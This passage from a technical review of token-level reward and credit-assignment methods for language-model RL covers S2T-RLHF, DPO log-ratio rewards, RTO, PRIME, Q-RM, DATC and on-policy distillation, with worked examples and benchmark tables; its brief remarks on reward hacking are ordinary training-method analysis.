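where w is the token's share, λ sets the strength of the adjustment and clip limits extreme values. With λ = 0.5, a token with twice the average share gets 1.5 times A, unless the limit applies. The shares are never negative, so S2T-RLHF has the same weakness as ABC and gives positive credit to a false sentence in an answer with a positive advantage.

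The main experiments trained Gemma-2-9B on a public dataset of preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness. The table gives averages over three random seeds for the first 1,000 training steps ("early") and for steps 5,000 to 6,000 ("late"). Objective change is the average jump in PPO's objective between logged checkpoints, so a lower figure means smoother training.

| Division of the reward | Objective change, early | Objective change, late | KL from reference model, late | Variance of rewards, late |
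|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0113 | 0.0111 | 0.0052 | 0.24 |
| Sentences only | 0.0013 | 0.0087 | 0.0062 | 0.40 |
| Tokens only | 0.0062 | 0.0095 | 0.0090 | 0.43 |
| Sentences, then tokens | 0.0010 | 0.0072 | 0.0084 | 0.45 |

The evidence that S2T-RLHF makes training more stable is mixed. It had the smallest average jumps in both periods, but the reported spread around each average is larger than the average itself. Late in training, the policy had also moved further from the reference model and had more variable rewards than under ordinary RLHF.

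In a stress test with about three times the usual learning rate, rewards fell below zero for much of the run under ABC and SCAR, a method that splits the score among tokens according to their estimated marginal contributions. S2T-RLHF avoided this collapse, but Chen and colleagues present the test as a single illustrative run.

GPT-4o-mini preferred S2T-RLHF's answers in about 53% of comparisons with ordinary RLHF, and ordinary RLHF's in about 37%. The margins were smaller against ABC (52% to 38%) and SCAR (48% to 43%). Giving every sentence an equal share instead of using the bargaining rule lowered the win rate against ordinary RLHF by only two percentage points, but made the jumps in the objective about six times as large.

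A training step took 21.2 seconds, compared with 11.7 for ordinary RLHF and 13.2 for ABC. Most of the extra time went to rescoring answers with words deleted.

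## Token rewards from a model's own probabilities: RTO and PRIME

DPO provides token rewards without the repeated rescoring that S2T-RLHF needs. Its reward for an answer compares the probabilities that two language models give to the whole text, and each model computes that probability one token at a time.

An answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each of which depends on the prompt and the tokens before it. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, so DPO's log-ratio reward splits into one term per token:

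β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) = Σₜ β log( π(yₜ | x, earlier tokens) / π_ref(yₜ | x, earlier tokens) )

A token's reward is positive if training made the token more probable and negative if training made it less probable. The table shows the calculation for a two-token answer with β = 0.1.

| Token | Probability under the reference model | Probability after training | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.3 | 0.6 | +0.069 |
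| Second | 0.4 | 0.1 | −0.139 |
| Whole answer | 0.12 | 0.06 | −0.069 |

The total is also 0.1 × ln 0.5, because training halved the probability of the answer as a whole.

Computing these rewards takes one pass of each model over the answer, and they need no labels for tokens or steps. Reinforced Token Optimization (RTO) learns its log-ratios from preferences between answers, while PRIME learns them from whether the final answer is right.

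### When a log-ratio is an advantage

Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, worked out what the token terms represent. They assume that every token has a reward, that an answer's reward is the sum of its token rewards, and that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model. They also assume that the trained policy π* is exactly the best one for those rewards under the KL-penalised objective. Then

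β log( π*(token) / π_ref(token) ) = reward now + V(after) − V(before)

This has the same form as a token's advantage, except that V is the value under the best policy instead of the current one, and it counts future KL penalties as well as future rewards.

Suppose a policy is again working out 17 + 26 − 3, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and β = 0.5. The reference model starts 60% of its answers with 43 and the other 40% with 33. Assume for simplicity that 43 always leads to the right answer and 33 never does. The value at the start is then 0.5 × ln(0.6 × e² + 0.4), or 0.79.

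| First token | Reference model | Best policy | β × log-ratio | V(after) − V(before) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 43 | 0.60 | 0.917 | +0.21 | 1 − 0.79 |
| 33 | 0.40 | 0.083 | −0.79 | 0 − 0.79 |

All later tokens get a log-ratio of zero, because the outcome no longer depends on them. In this ideal case, the token that decided the answer gets all the credit or blame.

The original token rewards still can't be recovered from the log-ratios, because comparisons of whole answers determine those rewards only up to potential-based shaping. Rafailov and colleagues prove that every family of rewards differing only by shaping contains one that can be written as a log-ratio. DPO selects that one, which is the advantage function.

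Unlike ordinary token scores, log-ratios come with a rule for choosing among equivalent rewards, because a model's next-token probabilities must add up to one. If a developer knew the correct log-ratio of every possible answer to a prompt, they could work out the log-ratio of every token. But a real dataset covers a tiny fraction of possible answers, so in practice how the reward is divided among tokens depends on how the network generalises from other examples.

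The direct evidence that the token reward generalises well is a set of illustrations. Rafailov and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model with DPO on preferences between summaries of Reddit posts. They took a correct summary of a post about a job offer and changed the offer from 38k to 250k and "entry level" to "management". The log-ratios changed at both edits and stayed about the same on the other tokens. Rafailov and colleagues describe this as a qualitative result that needs larger tests.

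They also tested the log-ratios indirectly. Under their assumptions, searching for the answer with the highest KL-penalised reward is the same as searching for the most probable text under the DPO policy. Keeping five partial summaries at a time during the search, instead of one, raised the win rate by 10% to 15%. Wider searches produced much longer summaries and lower win rates, which suggests these searches were exploiting errors in the implied reward.

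### RTO: DPO's log-ratios inside PPO

Zhong, Shan and colleagues (2024), in *DPO Meets PPO*, introduced RTO, which uses a DPO model as a source of rewards instead of as the final policy. The method appeared at the ICML conference in 2025. It works as follows:

1. Train a model with DPO on a dataset of preferences.
2. Start a new policy from the reference model and have it answer a batch of prompts.
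3. Give every token the reward below.
4. Update the policy with PPO, then return to step 2.

reward(t) = β₁ log( π_dpo / π_ref ) − β₂ log( π / π_ref )

The first term is the DPO model's log-ratio for the token, and the second is the usual KL penalty on the current policy π. The last token also receives a score for the whole answer from an ordinary reward model.

Zhong and colleagues added the whole-answer score because it helps prevent extremely long or short answers. Log-ratio rewards may lead to such answers because their average sign depends on which model the tokens are sampled from. In the example with 43 and 33, the average reward is −0.19 for tokens sampled from the reference model and +0.13 for tokens sampled from the best policy. The same signs hold for any two models that differ. Early in training, when the policy resembles the reference model, extra tokens therefore tend to lower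 the total reward. As the policy approaches the DPO model, extra tokens tend to raise the total, unless the KL penalty outweighs their rewards.

### RTO's sample-complexity claim

Zhong and colleagues argue that token rewards can greatly reduce the number of answers a learner has to try. Suppose that an answer has H tokens, each chosen from A possibilities, and that its reward is the log of its probability under an ideal model. A learner that receives only whole-answer rewards may need to try all A^H answers to find the best one. With a reward for every token, it needs at most about

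A^min(ξ + 1, H)

where ξ is a number such that the ideal model gives some answer a probability of at least A^(−ξ). With two choices for each of ten tokens and a best answer whose probability is at least 1/8, ξ is 3. The learner then needs 16 answers instead of 1,024. It saves so many because the token rewards show the probability of every opening. Once an opening's probability falls below 1/8, no continuation of it can be the best answer, so the learner can discard them all together.

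This argument assumes that the learner receives correct token rewards. RTO has to estimate them from preferences between whole answers, and the count of 16 does not include those comparisons.

A second theorem does cover learning from preferences. It assumes a linear reward and uses pessimism, like the analysis by Zhu and colleagues. If the data cover the best policy's answers reasonably well, the gap between the learned policy and the best one shrinks in proportion to 1/√n for n comparisons. But the bound contains a constant that grows exponentially with the number of tokens, unless the largest possible token reward shrinks as answers get longer. The theorem is also about a theoretical version of RTO that does not use DPO's log-ratios.

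### RTO's benchmark results

The experiments started from a fine-tuned Llama-3-8B and used preferences from UltraFeedback. PPO used a whole-answer reward model with 8 billion parameters, while RTO took its whole-answer score from one with only 1 billion. SimPO is a variant of DPO that needs no reference model. The last three rows vary the point at which RTO gives its rewards.

| Training | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2, raw | Arena-Hard, style-controlled | Arena-Hard, raw |
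|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 13.2% | 8.6% | 9.2% | 8.9% |
| DPO | 17.4% | 12.2% | 13.2% | 13.8% |
| SimPO | 25.5% | 20.2% | 14.5% | 15.2% |
| PPO | 19.5% | 12.9% | 16.2% | 15.6% |
| RTO | 27.0% | 22.5% | 20.3% | 21.4% |
| RTO, paid at the end of each sentence | 23.8% | 19.2% | 19.0% | 19.7% |
| RTO, paid at the end of the answer | 21.1% | 13.1% | 13.1% | 12.1% |
| RTO, log-ratios cancelled at the end | 27.5% | 21.7% | 19.2% | 19.9% |

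RTO beat PPO by 7.5 points on AlpacaEval 2 after correction for length and by 4.1 points on Arena-Hard after correction for style. It beat SimPO by 1.5 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 5.8 on Arena-Hard. RTO matched PPO's result with about an eighth of the data and kept improving with more data after PPO levelled off.

The last row is the most informative. In that run, Zhong and colleagues gave the log-ratios as rewards token by token and subtracted their sum at the last token. The total reward therefore equaled the whole-answer score, yet the policy did about as well as under full RTO. When they gave the sum of the log-ratios as a single reward at the end, most of the benefit disappeared. RTO's advantage thus comes mainly from giving the policy earlier guidance, and DPO's own score for the whole answer adds little.

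These tests do not separate the benefit of frequent rewards from the benefit of placing them on the right tokens. In Chan and colleagues' dialogue experiment, spreading the reward evenly over the tokens accounted for most of the gain.

### PRIME: log-ratios fitted to right and wrong answers

DPO needs pairs of answers, but for mathematics and code a program can label each answer individually. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024) trained log-ratio rewards on such labels. The resulting model, which the paper calls an implicit PRM, is trained as an outcome reward model but can score any part of a solution, because the log-ratios of the tokens in a step add up to a reward for that step.

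Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, turned this into a reinforcement-learning method, PRIME. Its reward model is a language model π_φ, and the reward of a whole answer is

r_φ(y) = β log( π_φ(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) )

Training minimises the cross-entropy loss

loss = −o · log σ( r_φ(y) ) − (1 − o) · log( 1 − σ( r_φ(y) ) )

where o is 1 for a right final answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose that a solution has 400 tokens and that each is about 5% more probable under π_φ than under the reference model. The log-ratios then add up to about 20. With β = 0.05, the value PRIME uses, the reward is 1.0 and the predicted chance of a right answer is 73%. The loss is 0.31 if the answer is right and 1.31 if it is wrong.

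Log-ratios cannot always express the chance that an answer is right, because a model cannot make every answer to a prompt more probable. If the reference model already solves a problem 95% of the time, moving the other 5% of probability evenly onto the right answers makes each of them only 1.05 times as probable. Their reward is 0.003, which corresponds to a predicted 50% chance of being right. DPO avoids this problem because it compares two answers to the same prompt, so only the difference between their log-ratios matters. PRIME reduces it by dropping prompts that are too easy or too hard for the current policy.

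### PRIME's training loop

The policy, the reward model and the reference model all start as copies of the same fine-tuned model. Each round then has four steps:

1. The policy writes four answers to each of 256 prompts, and a program grades them. A mathematical answer scores 1 or 0, while code scores the share of tests it passes.
2. The reward model and the reference model compute a log-ratio for every token.
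3. The cross-entropy loss updates the reward model on these new answers.
4. PPO's clipped objective updates the policy.

The advantage of a token has two parts. The first is the answer's grade minus the average grade of the other three answers to the prompt, and it is the same for every token in the answer. If the answer and one of the other three are right, this part is 1 − 1/3 ≈ 0.67.

The other part is the sum of the log-ratio rewards from that token to the end of the answer, each minus the average token reward in the other three answers. An answer therefore gains nothing from extra tokens with average rewards. In the first round, the reward model is still identical to the reference model, so every log-ratio is zero and only the grades affect the policy.

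PRIME uses the token rewards directly, so it doesn't need to divide a response into steps. The difficulty of defining those steps was DeepSeek's first objection to process reward models. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) trains agents that take a series of actions. It treats each action as a step and adds up the log-ratios within it. It fits the log-ratios to pairs of attempts with DPO's loss, using a recent copy of the policy as the reference model. PRIME's loss could not use a preference between two attempts, but it does accept fractions such as the share of tests passed, so the paper is slightly too strict in describing PRIME as applicable only to tasks with binary outcomes.

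### PRIME's accuracy and efficiency

The main experiment started from a lightly fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The baseline used the same grades without the log-ratio rewards. The average covers seven benchmarks in mathematics and programming.

| Training | Steps | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH | LiveCodeBench | Average of seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 0 | 3.3% | 30.1% | 66.2% | 17.8% | 28.8% |
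| Grades only | 240 | 20.0% | 47.0% | 73.2% | 26.7% | 38.1% |
| PRIME | 240 | 20.0% | 50.6% | 78.2% | 27.5% | 41.0% |
| PRIME | 592 | 26.7% | 57.8% | 79.2% | 28.6% | 43.9% |

After the same number of steps, PRIME led the baseline by 2.9 points. The paper lists the baseline's average as 36.9%, which would make the lead 4.1 points, but the baseline's seven scores average 38.1%. The 15.1-point improvement over the fine-tuned model comes from reinforcement learning as a whole, and the grades alone account for 9.3 points of it by step 240.

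Cui and colleagues also report that sample efficiency rose 2.5-fold and performance improved by 6.9%. Both figures are based on the reward during training, which is how often the policy's answers to training prompts passed the check.

The final model averaged 48.9% on the five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 43.8% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, which Alibaba built from the same base model. According to Cui and colleagues, Alibaba used 2.5 million demonstrations, plus a further 618,000 examples to train a reward model. PRIME used 230,000 demonstrations and no separate data for its reward model.

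### What updating the reward model contributes

Math-Shepherd's experiments had shown that a frozen PRM becomes less reliable as the policy changes. Updating an ordinary PRM would require new step labels for every batch, but PRIME's reward model needs only the grades that reinforcement learning has already produced.

Cui and colleagues compared three reward models. One started from the fine-tuned model and learned from the policy's new answers throughout training. For the other two, they first trained a dedicated reward model, EurusPRM, on additional sampled answers, then either froze it or kept updating it. The first did best on both the training prompts and the benchmarks. They conclude that updating the reward model is essential to PRIME and that extra training beforehand hurts performance.

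The winning version was updated, but it also started from different weights than the frozen EurusPRM, so its lead cannot be credited to updating alone. Comparing the frozen and updated versions of EurusPRM is a fairer test of the effect of updating.

Updating the reward model also protects against only some kinds of reward hacking. If the policy finds a phrase that earns high log-ratios in wrong answers, the next update lowers the total reward of those answers. But a solution that reaches the right answer by faulty reasoning still counts as right, so the update raises its total reward. Its wrong steps can keep earning rewards as long as the final answer passes the check.

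### Q-RM: token scores from a separate model

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Discriminative Policy Optimization for Token-Level Reward Models*, doubt that one model should both generate text and supply rewards. A language model can assign high probability to a wrong answer, so a high probability need not mean a high reward. In a grade-school math problem they show, DPO's log-ratios gave large rewards to line breaks in both the correct and the incorrect solution, and mostly failed to pick out the amounts of money that determined the answer.

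Their alternative, the Q-function reward model (Q-RM), gives each token a score Z, which is the raw output of a separate network before conversion to a probability. It learns from pairs of answers through

P(w beats l) = σ( β · ( average Z in w − average Z in l ) − γ )

With their settings of β = 0.2 and γ = 2, the preferred answer's average must be 10 higher than the rejected answer's before its predicted chance of being preferred reaches even 50%. If the difference is 12, the chance is 60% and the loss is 0.51. Including γ therefore pushes the scores of preferred and rejected answers far apart.

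Chen and colleagues begin with a policy whose probabilities add up to one, as in DPO, and prove that its raw outputs rank the possible next tokens by expected future reward. They get the simpler formula above by dropping the term that normalizes the probabilities, assuming that the best policy puts nearly all its probability on one token at each step.

Dropping that term removes the constraint on probabilities that allows the log-ratios of whole answers to determine those of single tokens. Q-RM instead relies on the network to give similar tokens similar scores, as the segment rewards of Yin and colleagues do.

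In the experiments, Q-RM worked much better than log-ratios. The policy was Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, and every reward model was Llama-3-70B-Instruct fine-tuned on pairs of right and wrong solutions. The researchers used each reward model to train the policy with PPO and, separately, with REINFORCE, a simpler algorithm without a value network. Before this training, the policy solved 63.1% of GSM8K and 27.6% of MATH.

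| Reward | GSM8K, PPO | MATH, PPO | GSM8K, REINFORCE | MATH, REINFORCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-answer score | 66.3% | 27.2% | 67.6% | 29.6% |
| DPO log-ratios | 68.7% | 27.4% | 68.5% | 26.6% |
| Cross-entropy log-ratios | 66.1% | 27.9% | 65.6% | 27.8% |
| Q-RM | 72.2% | 33.0% | 72.1% | 34.5% |

DPO's log-ratios had no consistent advantage over a whole-answer score. Averaged over the two benchmarks, their results were 1.3 points higher with PPO and 1.0 point lower with REINFORCE. The cross-entropy row uses the same kind of reward as PRIME, but Chen and colleagues trained the reward model in advance, so the row does not test PRIME's updating of its reward model.

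The whole-answer and DPO reward models were also better than Q-RM at distinguishing right solutions from wrong ones, yet they produced weaker policies. Accuracy on whole answers is therefore a poor guide to the quality of token rewards. Training with Q-RM matched the accuracy of whole-answer training on GSM8K with about a twelfth of the samples. On MATH, Q-RM scored 31.6%, compared with 28.2% for a PRM trained on PRM800K.

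The advantage was smaller on general instructions. PPO with Q-RM scored 26.1% on the length-controlled version of AlpacaEval 2, and PPO with DPO's log-ratios scored 25.8%. Another method that averages token scores, *Preference-grounded Token-level Guidance for Language Model Fine-tuning*, scored higher than both, at 26.5%.

### Using the gradients of a reward model

A log-ratio compares two language models without using a separate judge of quality. In *Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients*, Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) keep an ordinary whole-answer reward model and calculate how a small change at each token would affect its score. Their method, DATC, adjusts the equal credit that GRPO gives to every token.

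After scoring an answer, DATC runs one backward pass through the reward model. This gives the gradient of the score with respect to each token's embedding, the list of numbers that represents the token as an input. From the gradient, DATC estimates how the score would change if each possible alternative took the token's place. The estimate for a candidate b, relative to the policy's average choice, is C(b). The credit of the token a that the policy actually wrote is

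d = [ p(a) · C(a) − Σ p(b)² · C(b) ] / s

where p is the policy's probability for a token, the sum covers the whole vocabulary and s is the scale that GRPO uses to normalise rewards.

Suppose the policy chooses between two words with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and their estimated effects on the score are +1 and −0.5. The average effect is 0.4, so C is +0.6 for the first word and −0.9 for the second. With s = 1, the credit is +0.29 if the policy wrote the first word and −0.43 if it wrote the second. If the first word had a probability of 0.99, its credit would be almost zero, because the policy would rarely have chosen the other word. This limits the credit for routine tokens such as line breaks.

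DATC then multiplies the answer's GRPO advantage A by a weight for each token:

weight = T · exp( A · d / τ ) / ( sum of exp( A · d / τ ) over all tokens )

where T is the number of tokens and τ controls how unequal the weights can be. The weights average 1, and in the main experiments none exceeds 4. In a good answer, tokens with high credit get the most reinforcement. In a bad one, tokens with low credit get the most suppression.

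Hu and colleagues trained four models on UltraFeedback prompts. The DATC figures are averages over three random seeds, and the AlpacaEval win rates are not corrected for length.

| Starting model | AlpacaEval, GRPO | AlpacaEval, DATC | Arena-Hard, GRPO | Arena-Hard, DATC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, base | 37.4% | 49.6% | 28.5% | 39.3% |
| Qwen3-14B, instruct | 72.8% | 73.7% | 73.6% | 74.9% |
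| Llama-3.1-8B, base | 9.7% | 12.6% | 2.8% | 5.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, instruct | 21.6% | 27.1% | 8.4% | 9.4% |

The gains for the Qwen instruct model are smaller than the spread between seeds. The gains for the Qwen base model are large, although the researchers compared limits of 2, 4 and 8 on the weights using the same benchmarks, and 4 scored best. DATC increased computing time by 5.7% to 9.1%.

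One experiment shows that the placement of the weights matters. Hu and colleagues shuffled the weights among the tokens of each answer, which kept them just as unequal but attached them to the wrong tokens. The Qwen base model's AlpacaEval win rate fell from 49.6% to 32.6%, below the 37.4% it reached when every token got equal credit. RED, which uses changes in the reward model's score as the answer grows, reached only 13.2% in the same setting.

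DATC's estimates are accurate only for small changes, and replacing one word with another can be a large change. They also keep the later text fixed, although a policy that chose a different word would usually continue differently. Because the weights are always positive, DATC, like ABC, can reward false sentences in good answers. The policy and the reward model must also share a tokenizer, which divides text into tokens. And because DATC directs learning towards whatever raises the reward model's score, it could make the model's biases easier to exploit.

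### Does a log-ratio measure a token's contribution?

In the example with 43 and 33, the difference between the two models equals the token's contribution, provided DPO has found the exact best policy. In practice, DPO training also changes the model's general writing habits. If labelers tended to prefer answers with short paragraphs, the trained model gives line breaks a higher probability everywhere, including in wrong answers. A line break then earns a reward even when it contributes nothing to a solution's correctness, which fits the pattern that Chen and colleagues found.

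The way log-ratios generalise adds to the problem. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) analyses how training on one answer changes the log-ratios of another. If only the output layer changes, the effect of one token on another depends partly on whether they are the same token. Suppose that "glad" and "happy" each have a probability of 0.4 at one point in an answer. An update that favours "glad" raises the log-ratio of "glad" in proportion to 0.52 and lowers that of "happy" in proportion to 0.48, because a higher probability for one word leaves less for the other. An ordinary reward model would tend to raise its score for both versions of the answer, since its internal summaries of them are similar.

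Results from *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* also cast some doubt on reading log-ratios as advantages. The advantage formula needs the reference model, but leaving that model out when scoring solutions did not reduce best-of-n accuracy. Adding step labels to the training data did not improve accuracy. This could mean that the log-ratios already contained the information in the labels, or that best-of-n accuracy does not reflect improvements in step scores, as the comparison of PRMs on ProcessBench had suggested.

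RTO and PRIME show that log-ratios are useful in training, but not that they are accurate for each token. In RTO's test with cancelled log-ratios, the total reward was correct regardless of how it was divided among the tokens, so rough guidance may have been enough. Shuffling the log-ratios within each answer, as Hu and colleagues did with their weights, would test whether it matters which token gets which log-ratio. Comparing the log-ratios with values estimated from rollouts would be a more direct test.

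The training method may affect the answer too. Many developers save memory by freezing the original model and training only an adapter, usually LoRA. Lafuente-Mercado (2026) argues in *ARCA* that an adapter keeps the policy so close to the reference model that the differences between them carry little information about single tokens. Rescaling can then make the problem worse by exaggerating those differences or nearly erasing them. If four tokens have differences of 0.001, 0.001, 0.001 and 0.007, dividing credit in proportion gives the last one 70%, although all four are close to zero. Adding 0.1 to each first, to avoid dividing by tiny numbers, gives every token about a quarter.

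Lafuente-Mercado instead measures how much the adapter changes the model's internal state at each token. In a small test on MATH with a 1.7-billion-parameter model, this method spread credit unevenly without concentrating it on a few tokens, but accuracy was only competitive with the alternatives. Adapters may partly explain the poor results of DPO's log-ratios in the experiments by Chen and colleagues, who trained all their reward models with LoRA and rescaled the rewards before reinforcement learning.

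## On-policy distillation: a teacher's score for every token

RTO and PRIME have to train a model on preferences or graded answers before its log-ratios are useful as rewards. A developer who already has a stronger language model can take token rewards directly from that model's probabilities. In on-policy distillation, the policy (the student) writes an answer, and the stronger model (the teacher) computes its own probability for each token. "On-policy" means that the student learns from text it wrote itself.

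The reward for a token is

reward(t) = log π_T(yₜ | x, earlier tokens) − log π(yₜ | x, earlier tokens)

where π_T is the teacher and π the student. If the student gave a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.05, the token earns ln 0.05 − ln 0.5 = −2.30. Suppose that only one other token was possible at that point. The student gave it 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.95, so it would have earned +0.64. The student picks each token half the time, which makes its average reward 0.5 × (−2.30) + 0.5 × 0.64 = −0.83.

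This average is minus the KL divergence between the two models' predictions. Adding up the rewards over an answer gives the same result for whole answers:

E[ Σ reward(t) ] = E[ log( π_T(y|x) / π(y|x) ) ] = −KL(π ‖ π_T)

Because the average is over the student's own answers, the divergence is the reverse KL. The expected total reward is never above zero and reaches zero only when the student's probabilities match the teacher's. The reward has the same form as the KL penalty in RLHF, with the teacher in place of the reference model. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation*, published in October 2025, notes that code that already has this penalty needs only a one-line change for distillation.

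The lab credits each token only with its own reward. Counting the rewards of later tokens too would be more correct mathematically, but it did not improve results. The teacher reads the student's text in a single pass, which takes much less compute than writing an answer, and it can score unfinished answers. *On-policy Distillation with Verifiable Reward* (2026) describes a version that uses more compute to compare the two models' probabilities for every possible next token, not just the one the student chose.

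In one of the lab's examples, the student answers a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan. The right answer is zero, because the ice melts, but the student treats the question as arithmetic. The largest penalties fall on the tokens that begin the misleading phrases. The wrong final answer gets no penalty, because it is predictable from the text before it.

### How this differs from imitating the teacher's text

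The older way to distill a model is to fine-tune the student on answers the teacher writes. *Extremely Sparse Supervision Incentivizes Reasoning Ability* (2026) explains that this minimises the forward KL, KL(π_T ‖ π), which is averaged over the teacher's answers.

The first difference is that a student that only imitates learns from the teacher's text, while in on-policy distillation it learns from its own. The imitating student never practises continuing from its own mistakes. If it makes an early error that the teacher never makes, the rest of its answer is unlike anything in its training data. Thinking Machines Lab compares imitation to learning chess by watching a grandmaster, whose games rarely reach the positions a beginner gets into. On-policy distillation is more like having a coach grade the beginner's own moves.

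The direction of the divergence also matters when the student cannot copy the teacher exactly. Suppose a teacher uses two good methods equally often and a faulty one 1% of the time. The table compares two imperfect students.

| Student | Good method A | Good method B | Faulty method | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses one method | 98% | 1% | 1% | 1.59 | 0.63 |
| Spreads evenly | 33% | 33% | 33% | 0.36 | 0.91 |

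The forward KL is lower for the second student, because the first almost never uses method B. The reverse KL is lower for the first student, because the second often does something the teacher rarely does.

On-policy distillation has a matching weakness. It can only strengthen tokens that the student sometimes writes, so developers usually start with some imitation.

### Compared with rewards for final answers

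The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) compares on-policy distillation with reinforcement learning from the same starting point, an 8-billion-parameter model that had already been trained to imitate larger models' answers. Alibaba's researchers trained one copy with reinforcement learning and another with on-policy distillation, using only mathematics and programming prompts. The teachers in Qwen3's distillation were larger models in the same family, with 32 billion and 235 billion parameters.

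| Training of Qwen3-8B | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH | LiveCodeBench | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 55.0% | 42.8% | 92.4% | 42.0% | – |
| + reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 55.5% | 94.8% | 52.9% | 17,920 |
| + on-policy distillation | 74.4% | 65.5% | 97.0% | 60.3% | 1,800 |

Distillation did better on all four benchmarks with a tenth of the computation. But the GPU-hours cover only the student's training, and the larger models had gone through compute-intensive reinforcement learning of their own.

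Thinking Machines Lab got a similar result with Qwen3-8B-Base. After imitating answers to 400,000 prompts, the student solved 60% of AIME 2024, and about 150 steps of on-policy distillation raised this to 70%. Extrapolating from the earlier part of the training curve, the lab estimates that reaching 70% by imitation alone would take about 2 million prompts and 9 to 30 times as much computation.

Another of its experiments used a teacher the same size as the student. The lab trained Qwen3-8B-Base with reinforcement learning for 70 steps, then used the trained model to teach a fresh copy of the base model. The copy reached the teacher's AIME accuracy in fewer than 10 steps, with 50 to 100 times less computation. The lab's explanation is that reinforcement learning uses most of its computation to search for a good strategy, while distillation copies a strategy that an earlier run found.

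It is less clear whether distillation lets a student solve new problems. In Alibaba's comparison, the share of problems solved at least once in 64 attempts rose from 90.0% to 93.3% on AIME 2024 and from 83.3% to 86.7% on AIME 2025, while reinforcement learning left both unchanged. Each exam has 30 problems, so each gain amounts to one problem.

Cui, Yan and colleagues (2026) looked for such problems more thoroughly in *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation*. They took two 1.5-billion-parameter teachers that other developers had made from the same model by reinforcement learning, and distilled them back into that model. Distilling one of the teachers raised the student's accuracy on recent AIME exams from 20.9% to 37.1%. The researchers then gave the original student 768 more attempts at every problem that only the distilled students had solved in 256. After they had also checked the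 solutions by hand, no problem remained that only a distilled student could solve. These teachers were no larger than the student, so the result may not hold for teachers like Alibaba's.

### Sparse rewards for the teacher, dense rewards for the student

In *Beyond GRPO and On-Policy Distillation*, Sang, Xu and colleagues (2026) propose a way to get a good small model from a limited set of problems with known answers. Developers usually train the small model on these problems directly. The paper proposes training a larger model on them first, because the larger model finds right answers more often and so learns more from a reward given only at the end. The larger model then provides token rewards to train the small one.

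The mathematics supports this in an ideal case. If the teacher is the best policy for a reward r under the KL-penalised objective, its probabilities are π_ref · exp(r/β) / Z. Substituting this into the reverse KL gives

−β · KL(π ‖ π_T) = E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) − β log Z(x)

The last term does not depend on the student, so matching this teacher has the same goal as maximising r by reinforcement learning, but gives the student a reward for every token. A real teacher only approximates the best policy, and if it has never trained on r, its probabilities may reflect r poorly.

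The full procedure has four stages:

1. Train the teacher with GRPO on the problems with known answers.
2. Have the student imitate the teacher's predictions on answers that the teacher wrote.
3. Continue with on-policy distillation on the student's own answers.
4. If some problems remain unused, train the student on them with GRPO.

The second stage makes the student's output more like the teacher's. Without it, the student may often produce tokens to which the teacher gives almost no probability. A token with a probability of 0.5 under the student and 0.00001 under the teacher gets a score of −10.8, and a few such scores can dominate an update.

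The main experiments used Qwen3-1.7B as the student and about 17,000 math problems. The table leaves out the fourth stage. Each figure is an average over 16 attempts per problem.

| Training of the 1.7B student | MATH | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO on the student | 75.9% | 19.8% | 17.1% |
| Distillation from the 8B model as released | 71.5% | 15.0% | 10.6% |
| Distillation from an 8B model that imitated a 120B model | 76.9% | 22.1% | 17.6% |
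| Distillation from a 1.7B model after GRPO | 76.5% | 20.6% | 17.1% |
| Distillation from an 8B model after GRPO | 79.3% | 25.2% | 20.2% |
| The same, without the imitation stage | 77.6% | 23.0% | 18.9% |
| The same, without the on-policy stage | 76.0% | 22.4% | 19.4% |

The student benefited most from a teacher that was both larger and trained on the task. Distilling from an 8B teacher trained with GRPO raised the student's MATH accuracy by 3.4 points over training the student directly with GRPO. The 8B model as released produced a worse student than direct GRPO, so size alone did not help. Dense rewards alone did not help much either, since a teacher of the student's own size, after the same GRPO training, gave a gain of only 0.6 points, which is within the margin of error.

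A larger teacher did not always produce a better student. After GRPO, the 14B model scored slightly higher on MATH than the 8B model (89.5% against 88.4%), but its student scored slightly lower (78.6% against 79.3%).

To test the fourth stage, Sang and colleagues used half the problems for the first three stages and kept the other half for the student. With the 8B teacher, GRPO on the second half raised MATH accuracy from 75.4% to 78.5%. The same amount of GRPO on problems from the first half reached only 75.7%, so the gain came from new problems, not from longer training. When the teacher was given all the problems, accuracy was 79.3% with the 8B teacher and 78.6% with the 14B teacher, compared with 78.5% and 78.7% when the problems were split. The evidence is therefore much stronger for training the teacher first than for giving it every problem.

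Two smaller replications gave the same order. The Llama student had 8 billion parameters and its teacher 70 billion, while the Qwen2.5 student had 7 billion and its teacher 32 billion.

| Training of the student | Llama, MATH | Qwen2.5, HumanEval | Qwen2.5, MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO on the student | 59.8% | 87.9% | 83.5% |
| Distillation from the teacher as released | 55.4% | 87.5% | 82.9% |
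| Distillation from the teacher after GRPO | 62.1% | 91.2% | 87.3% |

The method saves labels but does not save computation. Training the 1.7B student directly with GRPO took about 50 GPU-hours, while making the 8B teacher and distilling from it took about four times as many. When direct GRPO was given four times the computation, the student's MATH accuracy rose only to 76.1%, still below that of the distilled student. Alibaba's comparison shows a tenfold saving instead because it excludes the computation used to make the teacher.

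A program could check the answers to all the tasks, and no student had more than 8 billion parameters. The reported errors account for variation between test problems but not between training runs. The teacher and student must share a tokenizer, which in practice limits the method to models from one family.

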